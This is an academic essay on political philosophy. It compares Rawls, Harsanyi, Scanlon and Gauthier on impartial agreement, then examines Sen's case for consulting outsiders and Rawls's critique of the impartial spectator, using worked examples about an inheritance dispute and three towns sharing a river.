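Rawls also supports his principles with the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the option whose worst outcome is best. He illustrates it with three decisions whose gains and losses, given in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances the chooser can't control.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
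| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which guarantees at least $500, while the others risk a loss of $700 or $800. A chooser who treated the circumstances as equally likely and compared expected gains would also select decision 3, since its expected gain is about $633 and the others' are about $433 each. If circumstance 3 has an 80% chance and the others 10% each, that chooser would select decision 2, which then has an expected gain of $1,110, against $750 for decision 3. Maximin still selects decision 3 because it ignores probabilities.

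Rawls agrees that this is usually a poor way to choose. He thinks it makes sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer something intolerable under the other options. He believes the original position meets these conditions to a very high degree. A party doesn't know how likely she is to belong to a persecuted religion, and nothing she might gain would make up for losing the freedom to practise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later relied mostly on the intolerable outcomes and the adequate minimum, and little on the missing probabilities.

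The maximin argument works well against principles that might sacrifice someone's basic liberties, but it gives much weaker support to the difference principle. Suppose a rival scheme protects the same liberties and opportunities, guarantees a decent minimum income, and then aims for the highest average welfare. Its worst outcome is tolerable, so the parties don't need to be as cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports that Rawls came to accept that maximin alone can't justify the difference principle. He relied more on reciprocity. Under the difference principle, the better-off never gain at the expense of the worse-off, whereas under the rival scheme they may do so once everyone has the minimum. Rawls predicted that the poorest citizens under the rival scheme would feel left out and withdraw from public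 life. If a generous minimum prevented that, his case would be weaker.

### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in 1953, four years before Rawls first did, and reached a utilitarian conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) starts with a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist. This is only a personal preference, but the man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between social systems as though he were equally likely to take the place of any member of society.

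In a society of n people, his chance of being each one is 1/n. Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of the different members. His expected utility is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

The right-hand side is the average utility of the society, so a chooser who maximizes expected utility will always pick the society with the highest average.

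The principles people choose behind the veil also depend on their choice rule. If one society of three people has utilities of 2, 8 and 11 and another has 5, 6 and 7, Harsanyi's chooser picks the first because its average is higher, at 7 compared with 6. Someone behind the same veil who follows maximin picks the second, because its worst-off member has 5 instead of 2. Both choosers are impartial because neither knows their own place, but they still need a rule for weighing a loss to one person against gains to others.

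Harsanyi thinks maximin leads to absurd choices. A New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse Chicago, however small the chance that the plane would crash. He also argues that no one can avoid assigning probabilities. If a person can bet on a candidate either winning or losing an election, with a $100 prize either way, she treats the result she bets on as at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a person who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome were almost certain.

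The Chicago example is a weak objection to Rawls, who never recommended maximin for ordinary decisions. Harsanyi's point about probabilities is harder to answer. If the parties know nothing about their chances, it isn't obvious why they should act as though they will be worst off. Rawls had said that a party must be able to justify her choice to her descendants, and that maximin makes this easier. Harsanyi replies that every descendant except the worst-off could complain that she had given that person too much priority. Rawlsians answer that the parties choose once and permanently, with their basic liberties at stake, so a loser could never recover.

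Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle with an example. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, since he is worse off, but that according to common sense it should go to the other. But Rawls designed the principle for a society's basic institutions, so the example shows only that it would be a bad rule for doctors.

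Harsanyi's average principle and Rawls's difference principle may be closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Harsanyi measures utility by the risks people will take. By this measure, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. If people in the original position would be very reluctant to risk poverty, their utilities would reflect that reluctance, and Rawls concedes that the average principle might then come close to the difference principle on economic questions.

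Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is about moral ideals more than decision theory. Rawls models autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi models an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. This seems right, since Harsanyi also interprets the equal chances morally, as a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight. More recently, Lara Buchak has defended a form of utilitarianism that gives extra weight to the worse-off. Weithman (2024), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that she relies on an untenable version of Harsanyi's equal chances.

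Harsanyi's chooser also knows much more than Rawls's parties do. Harsanyi says that to judge whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish, she must consider how much the students like fish, regardless of her own taste. This is like Smith's sympathy, except that she accepts people's preferences as they are, while Smith's spectator can refuse to go along with a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racist preferences that people acquired in a segregated society. If the chooser counts these preferences too, they can help to justify the segregation that produced them.

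### Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the people in Scanlon's imagined agreement know who they are and how each principle would burden them. They pursue their own advantage, but they also want to find principles that they can justify to one another.

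To test a principle, we compare how it and its alternatives would burden people in each position they affect. A person can reasonably reject the principle if her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative. Under the rule that daughters nurse for free, the sister could object that she was given six years of unpaid work because she is a woman. If whichever child did the nursing instead got something extra from the estate, the brother could object that he would inherit less, by £40,000 on the friend's reckoning. The sister's objection is clearly stronger, so the first rule fails. This is true even if she has never thought of objecting, because Scanlon asks what a person could reasonably reject. But somebody still has to think of the objection, and both siblings might miss it if they take the rule for granted.

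The test excludes one rule but doesn't determine how much the nursing is worth. There might be several payments that neither sibling could reasonably reject. The brother also can't reasonably reject the alternative because he is unusually fond of money, since Scanlon relies on what he calls generic reasons, the reasons that people in a given position typically have.

Scanlon compares objections one person at a time. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him at once, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, so his colleagues must free him immediately. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being Jones or any viewer,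 would leave Jones there until the match ended if the audience were large enough.

This refusal to add up small complaints is the best feature of Scanlon's theory, but it causes trouble when the complaints are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others, each of the three has the same objection to being left to die. Scanlon argues that the rescuer must save the two, because otherwise the second of them could complain that his presence had made no difference. But this complaint decides the case only when we consider it together with his companion's, so Scanlon seems to be adding up complaints after all.

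No one in Scanlon's agreement can gain by making threats. Scanlon imagines neighbours discussing water rights with an irritable landowner who already controls most of the supply. Demanding a guaranteed minimum for everyone might be unwise, because the landowner could lose his temper and leave them all worse off, but it would still be reasonable in Scanlon's sense. The landowner's power affects what the neighbours can get, but it gives him no better objection to guaranteeing the minimum.

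Critics say that the results of Scanlon's test depend mostly on what counts as "reasonably" rejecting a principle. If we must already know that the sister's complaint is stronger, then the complaint seems to explain what is wrong with the rule, and the agreement adds nothing. Scanlon can answer that a complaint is decisive only in comparison with complaints against the alternatives, and that the aim of justifying principles to each person explains why we compare individuals' complaints rather than totals. That is a good answer, but people who use the test still have to judge how serious each complaint is, and Scanlon, like Smith, has no formula for this.

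### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier wanted to justify morality to people who care only about their own interests. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that such people would accept moral limits on their conduct as part of a rational bargain. They know who they are and what they own, and they measure their gains against what they would have without an agreement.

Each bargainer begins by claiming the most he could get without leaving anyone else worse off than if the talks failed. His relative concession is the share of that possible gain which he gives up:

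(claim − final share) / (claim − no-agreement share).

Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would choose the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

Suppose that if the siblings can't agree, a court will sell the house for £300,000 and divide the proceeds and the £100,000 of savings equally, after costs of £40,000. Each would get £180,000. But the sister loves the house and values it at £360,000. If she keeps it, the house and the savings are together worth £460,000 to the two of them, £100,000 more than they would get without a deal. Each can therefore claim up to £280,000. The larger concession is smallest when each gives up half of the possible gain, so each ends with £230,000. The brother takes the savings and the sister pays him £130,000.

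The friend had suggested £60,000, and an equal split by market value would require £100,000. In the bargain, the sister pays more than either amount because she loves the house. She gets nothing for the nursing because it doesn't change what either sibling would have without a deal. Gauthier could say that both siblings are £50,000 better off than they would be in court, and that neither has a self-interested reason to refuse.

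Rawls objects to using bargaining theory as an account of fairness. His example comes from R. B. Braithwaite, who used the theory to divide evenings between two musicians who can hear each other play. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play at the same time as Luke, and Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks the method goes wrong in giving Matthew more time because he minds the noise less.

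Gauthier tried to exclude the worst bargaining advantages by limiting what counts as a person's starting point. Bargainers may not keep gains they made by leaving others worse off than those others would have been without them. If slaveholders offered to stop using force in return for voluntary service, for example, the resulting agreement would not count as fair. But the limit doesn't remove differences in talent, or the advantage of someone who cares less about reaching a deal.

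Gauthier also had to explain why a self-interested person would keep a bargain once he could profit by breaking it. He answered that people look for trustworthy partners, so someone disposed to keep fair agreements will get more chances to cooperate. This works only if people can usually recognize a cheat. Even an egoist might accept Gauthier's argument, but it has the serious drawback of leaving out anyone whose cooperation would not benefit the others, including people with very severe disabilities. Gauthier accepted this exclusion.

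### Knowledge, motives and membership

The four theories differ in what the participants know, what moves them and who takes part.

| | What participants know | What moves them | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | General facts about people and societies, but nothing about themselves | Their own aims, which they don't yet know | Members of one society, through representatives |
| Harsanyi | Everyone's circumstances and preferences, but not which person they will be | Their own expected utility | All members of the society, with equal weight |
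| Scanlon | Who they are and what each principle would cost them | The wish to justify their conduct to others | Anyone to whom they owe a justification, in any country |
| Gauthier | Who they are, what they own and what they would have without a deal | Their own interests | People whose cooperation benefits the others |

Scanlon's test is much closer to Smith's than Rawls's is, both in what people know and in what motivates them. Rawls's parties are indifferent to one another, while Scanlon's participants, like people who consult Smith's spectator, care whether others could accept what they do.

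Sen says in *The Idea of Justice* that Scanlon is closer to Smith than Rawls is. Rawls confines the agreement to the members of one society, but Scanlon lets anyone a principle affects object to it, including people abroad. Sen also points out that more than one principle may survive Scanlon's test, so people can use the test without expecting a complete ranking of options.

Scanlon would therefore count the lodger's complaint as her own. If the family friend pointed out how the nursing had burdened the sister, Scanlon would welcome the help but weigh the complaint as the sister's. Smith would also ask whether the friend could share the sister's resentment after hearing both siblings.

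## Sen's case for letting outsiders into the judgment

None of the four contract theories gives the family friend a claim to be heard about the house. She has no share in the estate, and no rule for dividing it would burden her. Sen thinks a fair procedure should include her view anyway. He made the argument in a 2002 paper, *Open and Closed Impartiality*, and expanded it in chapter 6 of *The Idea of Justice*, where he argues mainly against Rawls.

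Sen calls the parties to an agreement the focal group. For Rawls, these are the citizens of one country. A procedure has closed impartiality if it aims at fairness among the members of the focal group and uses only their views. It has open impartiality if it also uses judgments from outside the group, to guard against biases that the members share (p. 123). The veil of ignorance stops a citizen from favouring herself over other citizens, but its impartiality is closed because it brings in no one from outside the group.

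### Arbitration and negotiation

Sen compares Smith's spectator to a fair arbitrator, who can come from anywhere, and a social contract to a negotiation, which is open only to the parties (pages 130–131 of the book). He immediately adds that Smith's outsiders come in "not as arbitrators" but as advisers, whose view of the problem can make the members' own judgment less partial.

The comparison is also loose on the contractualist side. Gauthier's bargainers do negotiate, but Rawls's parties have nothing to bargain over behind the veil. Sen concedes that a good part of Rawls's reasoning is similar to Smith's (p. 133), although he thinks Rawls misread Smith as an early utilitarian. Smith's method and the contractualist one still differ in whose judgment they may use, which is a smaller difference than the words "arbitration" and "negotiation" suggest but enough for Sen's argument.

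Sen also changes Smith's spectator. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) point out in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account* that Smith's spectator is an imagined figure whom a person consults about her own conduct, while Sen's spectators are real people in a public debate. They resemble Smith's "man without", the actual onlooker whose opinion can correct the "man within the breast". Bréban and Gilardone conclude that Sen was extending Smith for his own purposes, not just interpreting him.

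The change helps Sen's case. If the brother only imagines an outsider, he has to build her out of his own beliefs, so she is unlikely to notice anything he has missed. A real friend might notice it, but she can have prejudices of her own, and the brother may ignore her. Bréban and Gilardone think Sen never explains how hearing an outsider changes anyone's beliefs, and they suggest that Smith's account of sympathy could explain it.

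### Reasons for listening to someone

Sen separates two grounds on which a person's judgment may count (p. 108). Membership entitlement is a claim to be heard because one belongs to the group that decides. Enlightenment relevance is a reason to hear someone because their view may improve the judgment, whether or not they belong. A citizen has a membership entitlement in her own country's elections even if she knows nothing about the issues. A foreign engineer has no vote, but if she has seen a bridge collapse elsewhere, anyone planning to build the same type should talk to her. Sen objects that Rawls's original position recognises only membership, though he does not want to abolish it (p. 132).

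Neither ground covers the lodger, whose claim rests on how the decision would affect her. Sen treats such effects as a separate reason for listening to people abroad (pp. 129–130).

Sen also argues that people have ties across borders that don't pass through their governments. An American feminist who wants to help women in Sudan is not acting for one nation toward another (p. 142). In *Justice across Borders*, he gives the example of a doctor, whose duties to patients under the Hippocratic oath never depended on a treaty. *Justice and Identity* (2014) adds that people must decide by reasoning which of their many identities should come first. The appeal to cross-border ties is the weakest of his arguments for consulting outsiders, because a shared identity may give people duties to one another but doesn't make them better judges.

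### Three towns on a river

Sen finds three faults in closed procedures (pp. 138–139). The one other writers have discussed most is exclusionary neglect, in which a group ignores outsiders affected by its decisions. This can happen even when the members treat one another fairly, as an invented dispute shows.

Alder and Birch are neighbouring towns on a river, negotiating how much water each may draw. Cedar, a town downstream, has no seat at the talks. Alder and Birch can adopt plan P, Q or R, or fail to agree. The numbers measure how well each town would do, using the same scale for all three towns.

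| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Plan P | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Plan Q | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Plan R | 6 | 5 | 6 |

P and Q let the upstream towns draw so much water that Cedar has almost none. R gives those towns a smaller gain and leaves Cedar as it was. Several rules from the contract tradition and bargaining theory can be applied to this choice, and they lead to different results.

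| Rule | No agreement | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of Alder's and Birch's gains | 0 | 18 | 16 | 2 | P |
| Highest minimum, Alder and Birch only | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Q |
| Highest minimum, all three towns | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | R |
| Highest average, all three towns | 4.7 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | P |
| Smallest largest complaint, all three towns | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | R |

The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Compared with having no agreement, Alder gains 6 and Birch gains 3 under P, for a product of 18. Gauthier's rule also selects P, because the largest concession under P is Birch's, which is a quarter of its possible gain, whereas Alder would give up a third under Q.

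Behind a veil of ignorance, a party who doesn't know whether her town is Alder or Birch, and who follows maximin, chooses Q, which guarantees her 8. Q is as fair as a deal between Alder and Birch could be, but under it Cedar loses five-sixths of what it has.

If Cedar is also behind the veil, maximin selects R. The rule in the last row also selects R. It is a crude numerical version of Scanlon's test, which Scanlon himself never quantified. A town's complaint against a plan is the difference between what it would get under its best option and what it gets under that plan. The rule selects R because the largest complaint against it is Alder's, at 4, while Cedar's complaint against either P or Q is 5.

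Counting Cedar doesn't always protect it, though. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of living in any of the three towns, selects P because the gains upstream add up to more than Cedar's loss. Smith's ban on injuring one person for another's greater benefit excludes both P and Q, provided that Cedar is entitled to its present share. If Cedar had secured its water years ago by threatening to burn the upstream mills, taking some of it back might not be an injury. The table doesn't include the history of the river, which a spectator would have to know before he could apply the ban.

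The example is awkward for Sen. Counting Cedar was enough for both maximin and the complaint rule to select R, without advice from anyone who had no stake in the river. Exclusionary neglect is therefore a reason to enlarge the membership, which a contract theorist can accept without giving up the theory. Scanlon already includes everyone a principle affects. To show that the towns should also consult a stranger from another valley, Sen needs a case in which all three towns make the same mistake.

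### Can one contract cover everyone?

Rawls enlarges the membership in two stages. Each society first chooses its own principles, and then representatives of different peoples meet in a second original position to settle how their societies should treat one another. Sen thinks this leaves too much out (pp. 140–143). The societies have unequal resources and opportunities, and some relations across borders don't fit the model of one people affecting another, such as a transnational corporation registering wherever taxes are lowest or the American feminist's ties to women in Sudan.

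The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a single Rawlsian original position that includes every individual in the world. Sen calls a contract on that scale "deeply unrealistic", now or in the foreseeable future. Riley (2011), in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, finds this objection hard to understand because the exercise is hypothetical. He adds that Pogge has drawn practical proposals from the idea, including a global tax on extracting non-renewable resources to benefit the world's poorest people.

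Sen's worry is clearer in *Justice across Borders*, where he points out that the world has no institutions comparable to a state's that could put a global set of principles into effect. This is a serious practical problem, but being unable to enforce an answer doesn't show that it is wrong. The three towns could work out that R is fair before they had a court to enforce it.

### When a decision changes who the members are

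The second fault Sen identifies, inclusionary incoherence, arises when a group's decision affects who will belong to it. He builds on Derek Parfit's observation that social policies influence who marries whom and how many children they have, and so who is born.

Suppose a country must choose between two sets of institutions (pp. 145–146). Set A would lead to a population of 5 million, and Set B to the same 5 million people plus another million. If all 6 million take part in the original position and choose A, a million of the participants will never exist. If only the 5 million take part and choose B, a million people will live under institutions they had no part in choosing. Enlarging the contract to cover the whole world doesn't help, because the world's population also depends on what people decide. Sen extends the objection to Scanlon, whose test depends on what people could reasonably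 reject. But people who would never exist under an arrangement can't reject the rules that lead to it.

One reply is that the parties are only representatives, so it doesn't matter who they are. Sen answers that the people they represent would still vary with the choice (p. 148). This variation would be harmless only if population size made no difference to how a society should be organised, and if every possible population had the same values.

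Riley has a better reply. He says it is coherent to ask how the members of one living generation would reason, without giving a voice to everyone who might ever be born. Rawls's parties are already contemporaries, so this fits his theory and settles who is in the group. It removes the incoherence but introduces some exclusionary neglect, because the extra million become outsiders whose lives depend on the decision. Rawls has to protect them through the requirement he uses to protect other generations, which was not meant to settle how many people there should be.

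The spectator avoids the puzzle because he doesn't have to belong to the population he is judging. Sen emphasizes this, but he also admits that the spectator would still face a very difficult ethical question about population size (p. 149). The spectator may be well placed to consider that question and still not know how to answer it.

### Mistakes that the whole group shares

The third fault, procedural parochialism, is the one that supports consulting people with no stake. A procedure has this fault when it fails to test prejudices that all its participants share. The veil of ignorance hides each party's own position but not her general beliefs, so if everyone holds the same false beliefs, nothing in the procedure will correct them.

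Suppose people in all three towns believe that the river refills every spring, however much they draw from it. A party behind a veil that covers Alder, Birch and Cedar believes it too, and every number in the table depends on it. An engineer from another valley has watched a similar river run dry. She belongs to none of the towns and gains nothing from any of the plans. Although she has no claim to be heard, the towns would be foolish not to ask her about what she saw.

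Moral errors are more complicated. Suppose everyone in the valley regards carrying water as women's work and leaves it out when comparing the plans. The veil might expose this mistake, because a party who could turn out to be a woman has reason to count the labour. It probably won't if the parties also believe, as a general fact about people, that women don't find the work tiring. The veil is good at revealing when some members take advantage of others, but much worse at revealing false beliefs that make this look harmless.

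Rawls asked his readers to imagine a closed society, with no relations to any other, so that they could concentrate on the main questions without "distracting details". Sen asks whether ideas and experiences from elsewhere are really details of that kind (pp. 150–151). This is a little unfair, because Rawls was leaving out foreign relations to simplify his subject, not advising people to ignore foreign arguments. Sen knows this, and says it would be preposterous to accuse Rawls himself of parochialism (p. 126). He quotes a letter of 1991 in which Rawls described his view of world society as "kind of" cosmopolitan. Sen's complaint is that the original position contains no step that would force a society to examine its local values from outside.

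Some people would not call this a fault. Sen mentions the Taliban's demand, before the invasion of Afghanistan, that only a group of Islamic clerics committed to Sharia should try Osama bin Laden (pp. 149–150). The demand allowed for impartiality in principle, since the clerics were not supposed to do bin Laden any favours, but it restricted the judges to people who accepted one religious code. Some communitarians also see nothing wrong with a community judging by its own values. Parochialism is therefore a fault only in theories meant to do more than express a community's own values, and Sen thinks Rawls's is one of them.

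Riley replies that outsiders may or may not see more clearly, and that the whole point of Rawls's model is impartiality. Sen can agree with the first point, since he says that views from elsewhere may turn out to be irrelevant (p. 130). The second misses his point, because Alder, Birch and Cedar could be perfectly impartial toward one another and still be wrong about the river. Only evidence can settle whether real outsiders correct moral errors, as Smith hoped when he criticised the Athenians for accepting infanticide.

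### Agreement without a complete ranking

If anyone's view may be heard, the views will conflict. Sen's best-known example of a conflict among fair-minded people is a quarrel between three children over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. An impartial judge could accept each child's reason, and removing the judge's self-interest doesn't settle who should get the flute.

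Suppose the three towns consult two impartial spectators. One ranks the options R, Q, P, no agreement. She thinks failing to agree would waste the river, and she likes the even split in Q. The other ranks them R, no agreement, P, Q. He would rather have no deal than one that ruins Cedar, and he prefers P to Q because P produces slightly more in total.

The spectators all rank R above P, Q and no agreement, but they disagree about every pair among those three options. Sen calls the shared part of people's rankings their intersection (pp. 104–105). It is a partial ordering, and here it is enough to choose R, although the spectators have different reasons and would never agree on a full theory of how to share water.

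But if Alder refuses to consider R, the spectators have no shared judgment about any of the remaining options. In Sen's terms, each option is maximal (the shared ranking puts nothing above it), but none is best (at least as good as every other) (p. 105). The method would let the towns choose any of them, including the two that leave Cedar with 1.

Sen distinguishes two ways a ranking can be incomplete (pp. 107–108). It may be incomplete for now, because someone still has to collect facts or finish a calculation. For example, learning how Cedar acquired its water might lead the spectators to agree about P and Q. It may also be incomplete because a person has considered everything and concluded that two options can't be ranked in terms of justice. Sen doesn't regard this second kind as a failure of the theory. We can be sure that persistent famine in a rich world is unjust without knowing exactly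 how heavily a country should tax petrol (p. 103).

Riley suspects that this concedes too much. He says that if the demands of justice really conflict, there may be no grounds for even rough comparisons. That doesn't follow, since the two spectators disagree about what matters and still compare R with every other option. But spectators' rankings may not overlap at all, and the more outsiders the towns consult, the fewer rankings all of them are likely to share. If a third spectator put P first, the spectators would no longer agree on the best option.

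### Valentini's reply

Sen connects his argument about outsiders to a broader attack on theories that describe a perfectly just society. He says that people can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain (p. 102), and knowing about Everest wouldn't settle which of the two is higher. Valentini thinks most of this attack depends on misdescribing what Rawls was trying to do.

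She accepts that people can recognise arbitrary arrest as unjust without any picture of perfect justice. But they already agree about such cases, so they hardly need a theory for them. They need one to decide, for instance, whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is worse than one that leaves some of them destitute. This is a good objection to relying on partial orderings, because the shared ranking tends not to cover the cases people want help with.

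Valentini also points out that Rawls's principles do compare societies, both by whether they respect basic liberties and by how the worst-off fare. The river dispute supports her point. If we compare the plans by their worst-off town, and break ties by the next worst-off, we get the complete ranking R, no agreement, Q, P. That settles every pair on which the two spectators disagreed. Sen still doubts whether all impartial people must accept a rule that gives the worst-off complete priority (pp. 103–104), and they probably need not.

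She does not find Rawls inflexible either. He tested his principles against people's considered judgments about cases and was willing to revise either when they conflicted, a method he called reflective equilibrium. In his later work he accepted that there is more than one reasonable liberal conception of justice.

Sen thinks Rawls confines justice to single countries because only states have institutions that can deliver it. According to Valentini, the reason is moral. Rawls and those who agree with him on this believe that demanding duties of justice hold only among people who stand in certain relations, such as living under the same coercive institutions or producing goods together, and that these relations don't exist worldwide. A critic has to dispute one of those two beliefs. Sen's remarks about trade and war partly challenge the second, though a country can affect foreigners' lives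 without having the kind of relation with them that Rawls had in mind.

Sen's objection about procedural parochialism still stands. Valentini accepts that objectivity requires people to avoid national parochialism as well as personal bias, and she calls the idea of consulting members of other societies interesting. Accepting the objection doesn't require abandoning Rawls. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. Reflective equilibrium seems a natural place for it, since an outsider's remark can unsettle a judgment that everyone at home took as fixed. But Rawls's method permits people to seek such remarks without requiring it, and a society comfortable with its prejudices has little reason to do so.

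Valentini herself objects that Sen must also limit which views public reasoning includes. In many societies, people believe women are inferior to men. If public reasoning includes this view, it will contain positions that nobody can reconcile. If it excludes the view because all people are equal, Sen relies on the same commitment as Rawls, and his procedure is not much more inclusive than Rawls's.

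Sen can answer part of this by pointing out that outsiders only advise. The people of Alder can listen to a visitor who thinks women's labour doesn't count, ask for his reasons and reject them, just as they can listen to the engineer and check her claim about the river by measuring the flow. But to reject the visitor's reasons, they must already believe that women count equally, and Valentini is right about that.

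## Rawls's objections to the spectator and the replies

Long before Sen recommended Smith's spectator, Rawls had considered and rejected a similar figure. In sections 5 and 30 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that a spectator who sympathises with everybody becomes a utilitarian and is impartial in the wrong way. Without the sympathy, we know too little about the spectator to work out what he would approve of.

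Sen replied that Rawls had misread Smith as an early utilitarian. Sen is largely right, but his reply doesn't refute Rawls, who argued only that a spectator who judges in a certain way will be a utilitarian. That argument doesn't apply to Smith if his spectator judges differently, but it still holds against anyone whose spectator does judge that way.

### Hume's spectator, Firth's observer and Rawls's target

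Rawls starts from a definition he calls reminiscent of Hume and Smith: a social system is right when an ideally rational and impartial spectator who knows all the relevant circumstances would approve of it from a general point of view. His footnote cites Hume and Smith alongside Firth, who wrote almost two centuries later and had a very different spectator in mind.

Hume wanted to explain how people who mostly pursue their own interests can agree in their moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that they set those interests aside in imagination and judge conduct as a "judicious spectator" would, by its effects on everyone concerned. This is Hume's general point of view. A shopkeeper who adopts it can admit that his rival's generosity is a good quality, because he feels by sympathy some of the pleasure it gives the rival's neighbours.

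In a 1952 paper on the meaning of moral words, Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them as vividly as if he were perceiving them, an ability Firth called omnipercipience. He has no particular interests or emotions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. He accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that we have no clear way of knowing how such an observer would react, or why his reactions should bind or motivate us.

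Rawls's own target combines Firth's knowledge with Hume's sympathy.

| | What he knows | What he feels | Human limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's judicious spectator | How conduct affects the people it touches | Some of their pleasure and pain | Ordinary people can take up his view, though the feeling is often weak |
| Firth's ideal observer | Every non-moral fact, vividly | No particular interests or emotions | Almost none |
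| Rawls's sympathetic spectator | Everything relevant | Everyone's desires, as if they were his own | None |
| Smith's impartial spectator | The situation and motives of the people involved | His own response to each person's situation, which may differ from theirs | Luck sways him, and he enters into some hardships more easily than others |

The difference between Hume and Smith matters most for Rawls's argument. AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* notes that a spectator who catches feelings by contagion, as Hume's does, can only have a version of what the other person feels. He can add these feelings up, but unlike Smith's spectator, he has no response of his own to judge them by.

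Rawls seems to have read little of Smith for this purpose. He cites pages from an anthology, and AdamSmithWorks' *Readings of Smith by Contemporary Political Philosophers* (2021) points out that this part of Smith's text, on mutual sympathy, never mentions the impartial spectator. Sayre-McCord holds Firth largely responsible for the idea that Smith's spectator is an ideal observer, and thinks Rawls helped spread the idea that the spectator is a utilitarian.

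Even Hume fits Rawls's description badly. Rawls says Hume was not, strictly speaking, a utilitarian. On his reading, Hume seems to have used "utility" to mean that institutions serve everyone's long-term interests, and he never spoke of some people's gains outweighing others' losses. Rawls also concedes in a footnote that, as far as he knows, no classical writer clearly asserted that we should merge everyone's desires into one system. The most explicit statement he could find was by C. I. Lewis, in 1946.

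### How sympathy becomes a sum

Rawls derives utilitarianism from sympathy in a few steps. Suppose, with Hume, that approval is a kind of pleasure, and that it comes from sympathy with the people an institution affects. An impartial spectator sympathises with all of them equally. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn, and the pains he imagines cancel some of the pleasures. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the satisfactions of the n people affected, with pains counted as negative, the strength of his approval corresponds to

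s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

He therefore approves most strongly of whichever institution produces the largest total.

In the example of the three towns on the river, the combined total for Alder, Birch and Cedar is 14 with no agreement, 18 under plan P, and 17 under either Q or R. The sympathetic spectator chooses P, which leaves Cedar with 1. He feels Cedar's loss as keenly as Cedar does, but he also feels Alder's and Birch's gains, which are larger.

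Rawls objects to treating many people's lives as one life. It makes sense for a person to accept pain at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart asked why it should not be equally rational to cause Jones pain if that is the only way to spare Robinson a worse pain. One answer is that the person who suffers at the dentist also escapes the toothache, whereas Jones gets nothing for his pain. The spectator misses this difference because he experiences everyone's gains and losses as his own, so that, in Rawls's phrase, "many persons are fused into one".

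Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, whereas this spectator is certain to live every life, one after another, and adds up the results. When the number of people is fixed, the two always agree, since the highest total is also the highest average. But if one set of institutions would lead to 5 million people with a utility of 10 each, and another to 6 million with 9 each, they disagree. The spectator prefers the second, with a total of 54 million against 50 million, and Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first, which has the higher average. Rawls calls the principle of highest total utility the ethic of perfect altruists, and associates the average principle with a single rational individual who doesn't mind risk.

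### Does Smith's spectator add people up?

In *Comprehensive or Political Liberalism* (2021), the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe gives the most detailed reply on Smith's behalf. The reply relies mainly on Smith's ban on injuring one person for another's greater benefit (III.3.6). A spectator who maximised total satisfaction would have to approve of many such injuries.

Ben-Moshe also finds respect for separate persons in Smith's discussion of resentment. Smith says that an injured person is angry about the harm but is enraged most by "the little account" the offender seems to make of him. He also says that our concern for a multitude is made up of our particular concerns for its members (II.ii.3.10). Carrasco (2010), in *Adam Smith's "Sympathetic Impartiality" and Universality*, likewise argues that Smith puts the individual before society and that his rules of justice express the equal dignity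 of human beings.

Carrasco adds Marcia Baron's distinction between impartiality in one's rules and impartiality in every decision. The rule that every mother should care more for her own child than for others is impartial because it makes no exceptions, although a mother who follows it is partial in her daily decisions. In Carrasco's reading, Smith requires impartiality at both levels only for justice. The spectator Rawls describes does not allow for this distinction, because he gives every satisfaction the same weight wherever it occurs.

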